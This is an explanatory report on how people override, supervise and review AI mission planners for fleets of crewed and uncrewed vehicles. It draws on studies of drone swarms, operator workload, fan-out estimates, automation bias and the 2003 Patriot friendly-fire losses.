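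The swap can still be the better choice because it reassigns fewer vessels, and each reassignment uses fuel and time and can confuse people. If the staff deduct p points for each vessel that changes its task, the swap is worth 17 − 2p and the full solution 19 − 3p. The swap scores higher when p is more than 2. For a boat that has not left harbour, p may be close to zero. For a crew that has spent an hour preparing for its task, it could be much higher, so a planner for a mixed fleet needs a separate penalty for each vessel.

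In *The MMP*, a shorter paper on the Munich planner, Strenzke and Schulte describe what happens without such a penalty. Their software built a completely new plan at every request, so it discarded good parts of the old plan and had to find them again. The new plan could also differ from the last one in many ways, which they say can confuse the operator. In practice this confusion was rare, because the planner kept every task the operator had entered.

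Time pressure is another reason to repair a plan rather than make a new one. The eight army aviators in Strenzke's study said they would wait an average of 113 seconds for a plan before take-off, but only about 35 seconds when the drones' sensors detected something over hostile territory. Without human input, the planner took an average of 13 seconds to find a first plan and 75 seconds to find its best one. A modern computer would be much faster than those of about 2011 used in the study, but bigger fleets offset that gain. A planner can also always show a repair immediately while it looks for a better plan.

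Heilemann and colleagues let pilots decide how much of an assignment to specify. A pilot could give a task to the whole team and let the planner choose the vehicle and the time. The pilot could also name the vehicle, choose a place in that vehicle's list of tasks, or set the exact start time. The planner then rescheduled any tasks that depended on the new one. For example, if the pilot has boat B inspect a buoy before it watches the strait, the watch starts later, as does any task that depends on it.

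For single-vehicle tasks, the pilots strongly preferred to choose each task's place in the list themselves, although the planner could have done it. For complex jobs that needed several aircraft, they gave the whole job to the team 81 percent of the time. Doing so was 9.5 seconds faster on average than assigning the parts one by one.

Those team orders produced 105 separate tasks, and the pilots moved only nine of them to another aircraft. Three pilots made all nine changes, each time because the planner had given the task to the pilot's own crewed fighter and the pilot didn't want to do it. The planner had treated the fighter as just another asset, much as the basic assignment formula treats the frigate like the boats. The easiest improvement would have been to ask the pilots beforehand which tasks they were willing to fly.

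### What the cost of an override leaves out

To measure how much an override worsens a plan, the software has to solve the problem twice, once with the person's instructions and once without. The Munich planner did this continuously. One copy, which Strenzke and Schulte call the "slave", kept to the tasks the pilot had entered and filled in the rest. The other, the "free" copy, planned from the mission order alone. The difference between the two scores showed how much the pilot's choices had worsened the plan, though the pilots in the experiments never saw it.

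Strenzke compared the two copies over 395 planning requests, scoring plans so that lower was better and a very good plan scored around −10,000. The free copy usually found better plans, with an average score of about 9 against about 4,500 for the plans that followed the pilots. In 117 cases only the free copy found any plan before the next request arrived, and in 43 cases only the copy that followed the pilots did.

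The pilots usually sent two drones along the main route and the third along an alternative, in case the main route turned out to be dangerous. The planner could not represent that possibility, so it put as many drones as it could on the main route and counted the third drone's trip as waste. By that measure, the pilots seemed to be making their plans worse. Strenzke concludes that the pilots' plans may still have been better from their own point of view. That seems right, but we can't tell from the experiment how much sending the third drone by another route was worth, because nobody scored the two sets of plans against a model that included the danger.

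The officer should therefore ask whether any reason missing from the planner's data, such as the skipper's flare, is worth at least the 1-point penalty.

Sometimes the planner finds a higher-scoring plan with the override than without it. This can't happen with a solver that runs to completion, because every plan that satisfies the override was also available without it. But the Munich planner searched for a limited time and kept the best plan found so far. Strenzke and Schulte show one case in which the copy of the planner that followed the pilot's choices overtook the unconstrained copy after 16 seconds, because those choices had guided the search toward better plans. On a problem too large to solve exactly, an experienced officer may improve the plan even by the planner's own measure.

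A number alone is also a poor explanation. Strenzke names as a weakness of the design that the assistant suggested adding a task without explaining why. In the frigate example, "19 instead of 20" is less helpful than "boat B takes over the search, where it is 2 points weaker than the frigate".

The pilots still took most of the assistant's suggestions. The assistant sent a message only when it detected a problem, such as a drone with no next task. The pilot could then request a proposal and accept or reject it. Pilots followed 55 of 74 pieces of advice and accepted 14 of 17 proposals. On a scale from −3 to +3 for whether the suggestions made sense, they rated advice about single tasks +1.7 and complete new plans +0.3, though only four pilots rated the plans and their ratings varied widely. A single task is much easier to judge than a whole plan, which is a reason to keep each proposed change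 small.

### Calling a play

Entering constraints takes attention that a pilot or a watch officer may not have. Miller and colleagues borrowed a solution from team sports, where a quarterback calls the name of a play and the other players know their parts. In their Playbook interface, a play is a named task with a set of permitted ways to do it and blanks to fill in.

In a rescue at sea, an officer might choose a play called "search area" and mark the area on a map. The planner then selects the vessels, routes and timing from the variations the play permits. The officer can leave those choices to the planner or constrain them by requiring or forbidding a particular boat. The software hides or greys out options that earlier choices have made impossible, and the officer can undo a choice.

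The officer overrides a running plan by calling a different play. The vessels in the new play leave their old tasks, which the planner has to redistribute. Calling a play also authorises every variation it contains. If "search area" permits a boat to switch off its navigation lights, the officer has approved that too, whether or not they remember it. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that a short command is quick but gives the person less precise control.

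Another limit is that somebody has to write each play in advance. Strenzke and Schulte therefore chose a planner that could combine single actions in ways nobody had defined, though this made the search much harder. The two approaches complement each other quite well for a navy, since crews could call plays for the situations they train for and add constraints for the ones they don't. Miller and colleagues presented a prototype for planning on the ground and reported no test with users, so their paper's evidence for plays is mostly the analogy with sport.

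The analogy is still in use. The crewed fighters that will direct the US Air Force's planned uncrewed wingmen, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, are known as "quarterbacks". D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that an F-22 pilot first controlled one in flight in early October 2026. Singsit (2026), in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, describes this as tactical control, though the high-level directives that Stassis reported sound closer to calling a play than to steering. Trevithick (2026) notes in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* that F-22s will be the first aircraft to direct the drones in service.

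The controls are mostly touchscreens. *Autonodyne’s Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo* (Singsit, June 2026) reports a demonstration in California that used a tablet and a beyond-line-of-sight data link. According to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026), the Air Force has ordered two drone designs into production and wants them to enter service around the end of the decade. How many drones each pilot will direct is still unclear, with past suggestions ranging from three to eight.

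Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, said on 1 December that the pilot's decisions will have to be simple, and compared the ideal interface to a phone. Simplicity would help with workload, but an interface with only a few large buttons limits how a pilot can disagree. If the choices are "continue" and "return", a pilot who wants the aircraft to stay but watch a different stretch of coast cannot enter that instruction.

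### Taking over one vehicle, or calling it back

The most direct override is to take control of a single vehicle. For example, an operator who sees boat B heading for fishing nets can steer it away by hand. This overrides the autonomy that steers the boat, but the planner may receive no notice of it. The planner would then keep counting B as watching the strait and reporting 20 points, even though nobody was watching it.

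The software should instead remove B from the list of available assets as soon as a person takes the controls. Without B, the best plan scores 15. The takeover lowers the score by 5 points for as long as it lasts, unless the operator carries out B's task by hand. When the operator hands B back, the planner must update B's position and fuel level before it assigns anything.

Swarms of many small craft perform much worse, or break down, when people intervene directly in the rules that coordinate the members, according to research by Coppin and Legras that Heilemann and colleagues cite. Heilemann's team therefore put a program between the pilot and the swarm. The pilot gives one order to the whole swarm, and the program converts it into settings for the members.

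Recall to a safe state is the bluntest control that works on a moving vehicle. A person orders one vehicle, or all of them, to stop work and enter a state that the staff chose beforehand. The order should take effect without waiting for a new plan. Recall only works if the order arrives, so vehicles also need instructions for what to do when they lose their communication link.

The staff have to define "safe" separately for each vehicle. A boat can often stop where it is, but not in a shipping lane or with another vessel in tow. A helicopter can hover only while its fuel lasts, so it needs somewhere to land. The Munich planner usefully required every complete plan to land the crewed helicopter in safe territory before time ran out.

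A recall can also affect vessels that nobody recalled. Suppose the commander recalls both boats because of a software fault. The planner now has only the frigate, which is worth 9 points as an escort and 8 in the search for the missing yacht. It will take the frigate off the search to gain one point, and most commanders would find that unacceptable. After a recall, the remaining vessels should keep their tasks until a person approves a change.

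### Keeping an override in force

Suppose the commander fixes the frigate on escort duty at nine o'clock, and at ten past nine a new weather report makes the planner compute the plan again. If the software treated the override as a one-time edit to the old plan, the new calculation leaves it out. The planner returns to its highest-scoring plan, worth 20 points, and sends the frigate off to search. The commander then has to repeat the order after every update, and will eventually miss one.

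The software has to store an override as a constraint and apply it each time it recalculates the plan. In a fleet that divides its tasks by auction, every vehicle needs a copy of the constraint, or a boat that a person has taken off an escort task may win it back with a valid bid.

A system from factory work shows what a weaker form of persistence looks like. Lamon, Fusaro and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Architecture for Dynamic Role Allocation and Collaborative Task Planning*, built a planner that offers tasks to human workers through a headset, and the worker can accept or refuse. A refusal raises the cost of giving that task to that worker, and the planner solves the problem again. The extra cost is

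largest normal cost × (refusals ÷ offers)

where the largest normal cost is that of the worker's most expensive task. In a test with one person and one robot assembling a table, the person refused a task that would have taken them 20 seconds and the robot 34. Their most expensive task took 26 seconds, so by this formula the refusal raised their cost to 46, and the robot got the job.

But refusing a task only makes the system less likely to assign it to that person. The formula also adds as much as 34 seconds to the robot's total if the robot is busy. If it had just started something else, its total would have been close to 68 seconds and the task would have gone back to the person. The system doesn't offer a choice the second time. A worker who refused a task that the robot can't do would get it straight back.

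That may be reasonable in a factory, where a worker's preference is one consideration among several and somebody has to do the job, but it would be a bad way to handle an order from the person in command. Both versions are useful in a mixed fleet. If a captain says the crew is tired, the planner could add a penalty for assigning the task to that ship. If the captain says the ship is unfit for the task, the planner should remove it from the list of candidates.

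Twenty-five people tried the system. They reported a significantly lower workload with the headset and the robot than when they worked alone from paper instructions, and agreed that the robot adapted to their decisions. The comparison changed the instructions, the help and the right to refuse at once, so it can't show how much the right to refuse contributed. It does suggest that people can accept a planner that asks first. The calculation takes about a second in total for a job with 50 actions and a team of 20.

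An override that never expires causes a different problem. The order to escort the merchant ship should end when the ship is through the strait, but other orders have no natural end, and their effect on the plan's score can change without anyone touching them. Fixing the frigate on escort duty lowers the score by 1 point. If boat B then breaks down, the best plan under the override has boat A watching the strait and nobody looking for the yacht, for 13 points. An unrestricted planner could reach 15, so the loss has doubled to 2 points. If boat A breaks down instead, the override doesn't lower the score, because the best plan has the frigate on escort duty anyway.

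The commander might well keep the order in both cases, but should get the chance to reconsider it in the first. The software could list every standing override with how much it currently worsens the plan, and alert the person who gave it when that effect grows or a task loses its last vessel. The software shouldn't cancel the order on its own. If the commander doesn't answer, the order should stand until the end point the commander set.

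### When two people give different orders

In a large operation, more than one person can overrule the plan. If the officer in charge of the convoy fixes a frigate on escort duty and the officer in charge of the rescue fixes the same frigate on the search, no plan can satisfy both.

When two officers give conflicting orders, the planner should keep the current plan, show both officers the conflict and what would be lost under each choice, and pass the decision to someone with authority over both. If the planner followed the latest order, the outcome would depend on who acted last, and the other officer might not know that anything had changed. Choosing the option with the higher score would be no better. The search would win by 20 to 19, but both officers may have information that the score doesn't include.

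Clear divisions of authority prevent many of these conflicts. Miller and colleagues suggest that a senior commander with many vehicles might give only broad orders, while junior commanders settle the details for a few. A navy could also give each vessel one controller at a time, with a formal handover. Handovers will matter for the uncrewed wingmen because, Trevithick reports, the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want their operators to be able to exchange control of them during operations. Both sides of a handover need the list of standing overrides, or the new controller may undo an order without knowing it existed.

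It makes sense to let several people recall a vehicle to its safe state but only one person return it to work, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken start, though not for a boat alongside people in the water.

Some conflicts are harder to see because the orders can all be carried out. Suppose the convoy officer fixes the frigate on escort duty, which alone lowers the plan's total by 1 point. Another officer, who likes boat B on the watch, fixes it there. That alone changes nothing, because B has the watch in the original plan. Together the two orders leave only boat A, the worst searcher available, to look for the yacht, and the total falls by 3 points to 17. The software has to calculate how much all standing overrides together lower the total, and show the result to everyone who gave one.

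### What to record

Apart from any legal duty to keep records, the staff need a log to find out whether their overrides helped. The entry for the frigate would include who gave the order, when, and by what authority, along with the plan on the screen at the time, the alternatives and drawbacks the officer saw, and the plan that followed. Each later plan should list the overrides that shaped it, so that nobody blames the AI planner for a person's choice.

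The reason for the override is the most valuable entry and the one people are most likely to skip. A few preset choices, such as "new sighting" or "crew unfit", would take a second to select, and the officer could add a spoken note. If "fog" appears twenty times in a month, the engineers learn that the planner is missing data on fog.

The log also has to cover the times when nobody intervened. If a veto window closes without a response, the officer may have agreed with the change or may have been on another call. The software can at least record whether anyone opened the message. It should also save the values behind each score, not only the totals. Strenzke could reassess the pilots' plans because the software had computed an alternative for each request. With the original values on file, staff can correct any that turned out to be wrong, such as the frigate's chances in the fog, and work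 out which plan would have been better.

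## How many vehicles can one person oversee, and when should that person step in?

Every override takes some of an officer's attention, and an officer has only so much of it. Researchers estimate how many vehicles one person can oversee from two measurements. Neglect time is how long a vehicle works acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time is how long a person takes to put it right when it needs help. The estimate, which they call fan-out, is

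vehicles per person = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose an uncrewed boat can search for 120 seconds before it needs a new area, and an officer takes 20 seconds to give it one. The officer can help six other boats during those 120 seconds, and so can oversee seven in all. The 120 seconds is the boat's neglect time. The idea comes from robotics, where Olsen and Goodrich used neglect time in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* to measure how autonomous a robot is.

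With seven boats, though, the officer is busy every second. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did much worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Each boat takes up 20 of every 140 seconds, so five boats would keep the officer busy 71 percent of the time, and four would be safer.

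Cummings and Mitchell also add the time that vehicles spend waiting for attention:

vehicles per person = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each boat waits 20 seconds, the estimate falls from seven to four.

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of delay in an experiment where 12 people each supervised four simulated aircraft. Waits averaged 35 seconds when the operator was busy and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed the problem. Including waiting time lowered the estimated number of aircraft one person could supervise by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how the software supported the operator. The 36 percent drop came with the most automated version, which carried out certain actions unless the operator vetoed them within 30 seconds.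 Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

### Where the formula misleads

The formula uses averages, but several vehicles often need help at the same time. If fog stops all seven boats at once, the last one waits two minutes while the officer deals with the other six. The formula also assumes that the vehicles are alike and independent. In a mixed fleet, a conversation with a frigate's captain may take several minutes, and one boat's breakdown can change the tasks of all the others.

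The waiting term is debatable too, because it treats waiting as if it used up the officer's time. That is fair when the officer is idle and unaware of the problem, but a boat in the queue is waiting because the officer is helping another boat, and the formula has already counted that time. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* suggests that even the basic fan-out estimate can be too low, since the largest workable team in its simulations always equalled or exceeded that estimate. The robots also surveyed an area much faster when the person helped them in a better order than first come, first served.

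In a study with human operators, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025, *Fan-Out Revisited*) found that the two most common versions of the fan-out formula overestimated how many robots a person could manage. They argue that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can work alone with how long the person believes it can. The larger the gap between the two, the larger the overestimate.

Suppose each boat can work for 120 seconds without help, but the officer trusts it for only 60 and checks it that often. The officer then has time for four boats instead of seven. An officer who expects the boats to last 240 seconds could in theory look after 13, but each would wait for help nearly half the time. Better boats wouldn't help the cautious officer until the officer trusted them for longer.

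### Directing the fleet instead of each vehicle

When planning covers the whole fleet, much of the officer's work no longer grows with each extra vehicle. Suppose that in half an hour an officer reviews the fleet's plan six times, for 40 seconds each, and every boat needs individual help once, for 60 seconds. To stay below 70 percent busy, the officer can work for up to 1,260 seconds. The reviews take 240 seconds, which leaves enough time to help 17 boats. Halving the time for each review would add only two boats, while halving the time for individual help would double the number to 34. In practice, the reviews would get longer as the fleet grew.

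DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, tried this with far more vehicles in its OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme. In the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, a commander in a virtual-reality headset directed small ground and air robots through a mock town. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. On the main test days, 81 to 93 real robots took part, alongside 30 to 125 simulated ones.

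The commander could not have managed the vehicles one by one. At 20 seconds per interaction, each of 100 vehicles would need to work alone for 33 minutes between interactions, but the flying robots' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Instead, the commander released stages of a prewritten plan and ordered tasks such as surveying a building, for which the software could choose suitable robots nearby. Adams, too, described this to Oregon State University as calling plays.

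The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. The estimate exceeded the overload threshold in 3.2 percent of 12,181 readings, or about half an hour in 17 hours. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations, correctly stresses that the workload crossed this threshold repeatedly. The headset couldn't track eye movements, so the researchers took the visual part of the workload from a model of a different job. This is a serious gap because the commander's work was largely visual.

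The two people who took turns as commander had helped develop the system and used it for hours every week. While one person directed the swarm, many others kept it running. Team members swapped batteries and watched for safety hazards, and an experimenter relayed messages. The trial didn't compare the results with those of a smaller swarm or a larger command team.

The commanders' comments are at least as useful as the measurements. When the software couldn't allocate robots automatically, they had to pick individual ones and were "stuck in the mud", unable to think about anything else. When position reports ran half a minute late, one said, "We were flying blind." On the last day the two commanders shared the job. One felt this reduced the workload, while the other felt it increased it, partly because they had to warn each other about possible conflicts.

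A newer study suggests a much lower limit for people who need to keep track of each vehicle. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked six professional drone pilots to supervise simulated building inspections on a three-dimensional map. The pilots stayed well aware of what was happening with 5 to 10 drones. With more, up to 15, they began to rely on alerts and react to problems. They could also fly one drone by hand while the others continued automatically. An early display zoomed in and followed the selected drone, but pilots complained that they lost track of the wider mission.

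### When human guidance helped a planner

Even when a person has time to intervene, doing so may not improve anything. Cummings and colleagues tested this with their bundle-algorithm planner, using a simulated task much like the one in Clare and colleagues' experiment with adjustable goals. In both experiments, operators could add searches and change the planner's schedules.

The software could find a better schedule about every ten seconds, but the researchers held these back and prompted the operator only every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, with a green light and a sound. Each participant completed a ten-minute session at each rate. For comparison, one operator completed 27 sessions, deliberately accepting every schedule and never adding a search.

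Participants who worked with the planner changed about 30 percent of its schedules. They found over 20 percent more contacts than the obedient operator at every prompting rate, and up to 50 percent more at best. They also covered up to 30 percent more area when prompted every 30 or 45 seconds, but not when prompted every 120 seconds. Human guidance made no measurable difference to tracking, which depends on rapid calculation, or to the number of hostile contacts destroyed, where the software followed clear rules. People helped most when they had an idea about where to look that the planner lacked.

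When prompted every 30 seconds, participants covered less area and found fewer contacts than when prompted every 120 seconds, while 45 seconds worked about as well as 120. Overwork probably wasn't the cause, because participants were busy only 44 percent of the time on average, with no significant difference between the rates. Some of the harm from frequent replanning was unrelated to human attention, since the obedient operator's vehicles also covered less area when new schedules came more often. Vehicles searched in their spare time, and longer gaps between schedules left them more of it.

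These results describe only nine of the 31 participants. The other 22 ignored the prompts at least some of the time, despite their instructions, and Cummings and colleagues left them out because the nine had performed significantly better. Comparing the best performers with the obedient operator exaggerates what an ordinary operator would add. The comparison also can't separate the benefit of changing schedules from that of adding searches. The nine had no military experience and played more video games than average, while participants who had served tended to dislike uncrewed vehicles, so a navy can't assume its own operators would cooperate as well.

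### When vehicles drop out

In *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues examined what happens when some of the vehicles fail. Twenty pairs of participants each used six simulated drones to search a disaster area for 20 hidden targets, with one person planning and the other watching the video.

In the manual version, the person planning assigned every drone. In the mixed-initiative version, software proposed the assignments and the person could change any of them. If the person moved one drone, the software rearranged the others around that choice. Each pair used both versions for up to ten minutes with all six drones working, and again with three dropping out at unexpected times.

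The software saved the pairs effort, but they found no more targets with it. When drones dropped out, the pairs made an average of 32 fewer mouse clicks with the software. They also completed an average of 5.9 tasks instead of 2.6, but the results varied so widely that only the difference for tasks at a single point was statistically significant.

The software's effect on workload depended on whether drones dropped out. When some did, the people planning rated their workload about the same with the software (29.9) as without it (31.0). When all the drones worked, they rated it higher with the software (35.2) than without it (28.9). Checking the software's proposals was probably extra work for someone who could comfortably manage six drones by hand. One participant said, "I would watch the next allocation from the corner of my eye".

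With the software, people still assigned drones by hand about five times per mission, compared with about 26 times without it. Some disagreed with how the software rearranged the other drones after an override, so they changed those as well. One override could therefore lead to several more. Some pairs also sent two drones to an important area in case one failed.

With both manual and assisted planning, every pair did the session without failures first. Performance declined over the experiment, apparently because people got tired, so fatigue may explain part of the drop that seemed to come from losing drones. The comparison between manual and assisted planning is more reliable because half the pairs started with each.

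### Adjusting help to the workload

If assistance adds work in quiet periods but reduces it in busy ones, software could offer help only when the operator needs it. Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026) present STAR-SKY, a simulator for testing this idea, in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*. Their pilot study put each participant in the cockpit of one simulated Rafale fighter, so it concerns how work is shared within one aircraft rather than across a fleet.

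Participants flew with no assistance, with an autopilot they could switch on, and with an AI that recommended when it should take over control of heading and altitude. They could accept or reject each recommendation. Average performance rose from 64 percent with no assistance to 81 percent with the autopilot and 89 percent with the AI. Average workload on a 20-point scale fell from 14.4 with no assistance to 13.4 with the autopilot and 12.6 with the AI. More than half of each improvement came with the ordinary autopilot.

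Practice may account for some of the rest. Each participant flew the three modes in that order and then repeated them, with only mission details such as radio frequencies changed. The AI flights therefore came two places later on average than the unassisted ones. A drop in performance on the fourth flight, when participants went back to flying unassisted, would be good evidence that the assistance had helped. But Paul and colleagues give only averages for each mode, and do not report the number of participants or any test of statistical significance. The study shows that the simulator works, but it is weak evidence that adaptive help improves performance.

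The wider STAR design may also let the AI take control without waiting for the pilot's choice when time is short, though this study didn't test that feature. If the AI did take control, the pilot would have to notice the change and decide whether to reverse it, at the busiest moment of the flight.

Another approach is to plan the operator's workload before the mission. In *Man-Machine Teaming*, Xie, Herpson and colleagues describe an algorithm that adds up the load from each drone flight, based on its length, its difficulty and the operator's skill, and subtracts some load for each break. If the total would exceed the operator's limit, the algorithm looks for another human or AI pilot. Its numbers are assumptions, such as a novice needing a break after about an hour, and the researchers tested it only on simulated operators.

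### Too often, too rarely or too late

Software can lead people to intervene too often. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, one version of the software highlighted future periods when several aircraft would need attention at once and suggested schedule changes. The three people who used it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked aircraft that needed help. Some of the suggestions solved one conflict but created another. In the busier session, these three took significantly longer to notice problems than the people whose software acted unless they vetoed it.

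A planner should not interrupt an officer for every small improvement. Cummings and colleagues note that a planner will rate a schedule as better even if it gains only 1 percent, while a person may reasonably be satisfied with the current one. The planner should prompt the officer only when the improvement justifies both the interruption and moving the vehicles.

More experienced people seem to wait longer before stepping in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a new point to head for. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced users, who gave the robot more time to solve its own problems. The statistics appear to treat each person's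 four interventions as coming from four different people, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. Each person also watched only one robot, so intervening early didn't take attention away from others.

An officer overseeing a fleet can save a lot of attention by waiting before stepping in. Suppose boats often pause at obstacles, and eight times out of ten they find a way round within 30 seconds. An officer who helps immediately spends 200 seconds on ten pauses, at 20 seconds each. An officer who waits 30 seconds helps only twice, for 40 seconds in total, and the two boats that needed help lose half a minute each. Waiting is clearly better in open water, but not if the boat is drifting towards rocks.

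Stepping in too rarely is harder to fix, because people can't deliberately help a vehicle whose problem they haven't noticed. Better alerts may help. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found that touch cues, with or without visual ones, improved awareness among people monitoring autonomous ground and air vehicles without adding to their workload. But the study measured awareness with a questionnaire, and people who feel better informed don't necessarily notice more.

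An officer who notices every alert can also act too late. Suppose a boat needs a new search area, which will take 40 seconds to set up. A moment later, the software warns that a helicopter must turn back within 30 seconds or it will be too far out to return to its ship. An officer who handles requests in the order they arrive will miss the chance to recall the helicopter. If the screen shows how long each decision can wait, the officer can recall the helicopter first, and the boat waits only a few seconds longer.

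## Do people overrule the right plans?

A reviewing officer can accept a good plan, reject a bad one, accept a bad one or reject a good one. A bad plan here means one that a fully informed staff would not carry out, like the DASH-2 plan that relied on an infrared sensor and did not account for the cloud.

Suppose a planner proposes 200 plans, 20 of them bad, and a reviewer rejects 60 percent of the bad ones and 5 percent of the good ones:

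| | Good plans | Bad plans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 171 | 8 | 179 |
| Rejected | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The reviewer rejects 21 plans, but nine of them are sound, and eight bad plans still go ahead. The number of overrides alone would make the review look excellent, because it almost matches the number of bad plans. Researchers call the tendency to reject sound machine advice algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

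### When is review worth it?

If the staff can always replace a rejected plan with a sound one, the review does more good than harm when the benefit of stopping a bad plan is more than three quarters (9 ÷ 12) of the harm of discarding a good one. In the frigate example, the next best plan scored only 1 point less, so discarding a good plan does little harm. But if the staff need an hour to find another plan while people are in cold water, some of those people can die.

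A more suspicious reviewer who rejected 80 percent of the bad plans and 20 percent of the good ones would stop four more bad plans but discard 27 more good ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a bad plan does about seven times as much harm as discarding a good one. To catch more bad plans without losing more good ones, the reviewer needs better information or more skill.

The same reviewer also becomes less useful as the planner improves. If only 2 of the 200 plans are bad, the reviewer stops about one of them and still discards about ten good plans.

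The value of review also depends on what replaces a rejected plan. If the planner supplies the replacements and one in ten of those is bad too, the 21 replacements add about two bad plans to the eight that got through. Review then cuts the number of bad plans from 20 to 10. If the staff write the replacements and do no better than the DASH-3 crews, whose plans were viable 48 percent of the time, about 11 of the 21 will be bad. The total is then 19, one fewer than without review.

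A practised staff should do better than the DASH-3 crews. The planner may do worse than one in ten, because if it has no data on the fog, it will probably repeat the mistake that made the officer reject its first plan.

### Who follows bad advice?

The largest experiment on AI advice in a military setting used members of the public. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They had 7 or 10 seconds to decide. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

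People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, their chance of switching depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. It was an estimated 20 percent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 percent for people with a little more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

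Some of the switching was probably sensible, though. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to defer to an adviser.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, separated good switches from bad ones. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They counted the four outcomes in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide. As a share of all the easier rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group, after adjusting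 for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The true gap could be wider, because wrong advice can mislead only people who start with the right answer. The cadets probably started with it more often, since they scored 77 percent in practice, compared with 52 percent for the public.

The cadets may have done better because West Point teaches them about AI, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove this. West Point also selects its cadets, and they took the test in 2025, when AI was far more familiar than when the public took it in 2022. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

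The study also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 percent of rounds. These figures are probably a poor measure of algorithm aversion. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds with AI advice would be expected. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. Kahn and colleagues defined following advice as switching to it, so a cadet who was already right, received correct advice and kept the same answer would count as having rejected the advice.

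An online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) provides better evidence of under-use. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own evidence. They also put in less effort when the AI's confidence was high. An officer could easily do both, approving plans with little checking when the planner reports high confidence and trusting a hunch too much on the rest.

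In both aircraft experiments, participants had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. An officer who sees the planner's proposal first has no earlier answer to defend, so they would probably follow a bad plan more often than these participants did.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado, shot down on 23 March 2003 by a battery protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The second was a US Navy F-18. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, found that the Patriot system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile.

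The board blamed several failures. The radio system by which friendly aircraft identify themselves "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Poor communication links left some batteries largely isolated, without other radars' information. The Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The board thought this suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

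Those nine missiles and two aircraft make 11 engagements, so 18 percent were against friendly aircraft, which matches the US Army Research Laboratory's figure. One fatal misclassification per 20,500 flights was enough to produce that percentage. Because friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles, a doubtful contact was much more likely to be friendly than the system's designers had assumed.

The board's public summary doesn't describe what each crew could have done, and its full report is classified. Britain's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the missile crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats and had not prepared them to identify false alarms.

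The introduction to a report on the Patriot from CNAS, a Washington think tank, describes the causes of the losses as "a complex mix of human and machine failures", so it would be unfair to blame them on careless operators. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's later efforts to improve the vigilance of Patriot crews, wrote the report. The crews also had reason to fear failing to fire. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), failing to launch could have meant thousands of deaths, while a wrong launch would kill fewer than ten people. When one mistake is so much worse than the other, a crew will accept many doubtful warnings. The crews were also right to fire at the nine missiles, none of which caused any damage.

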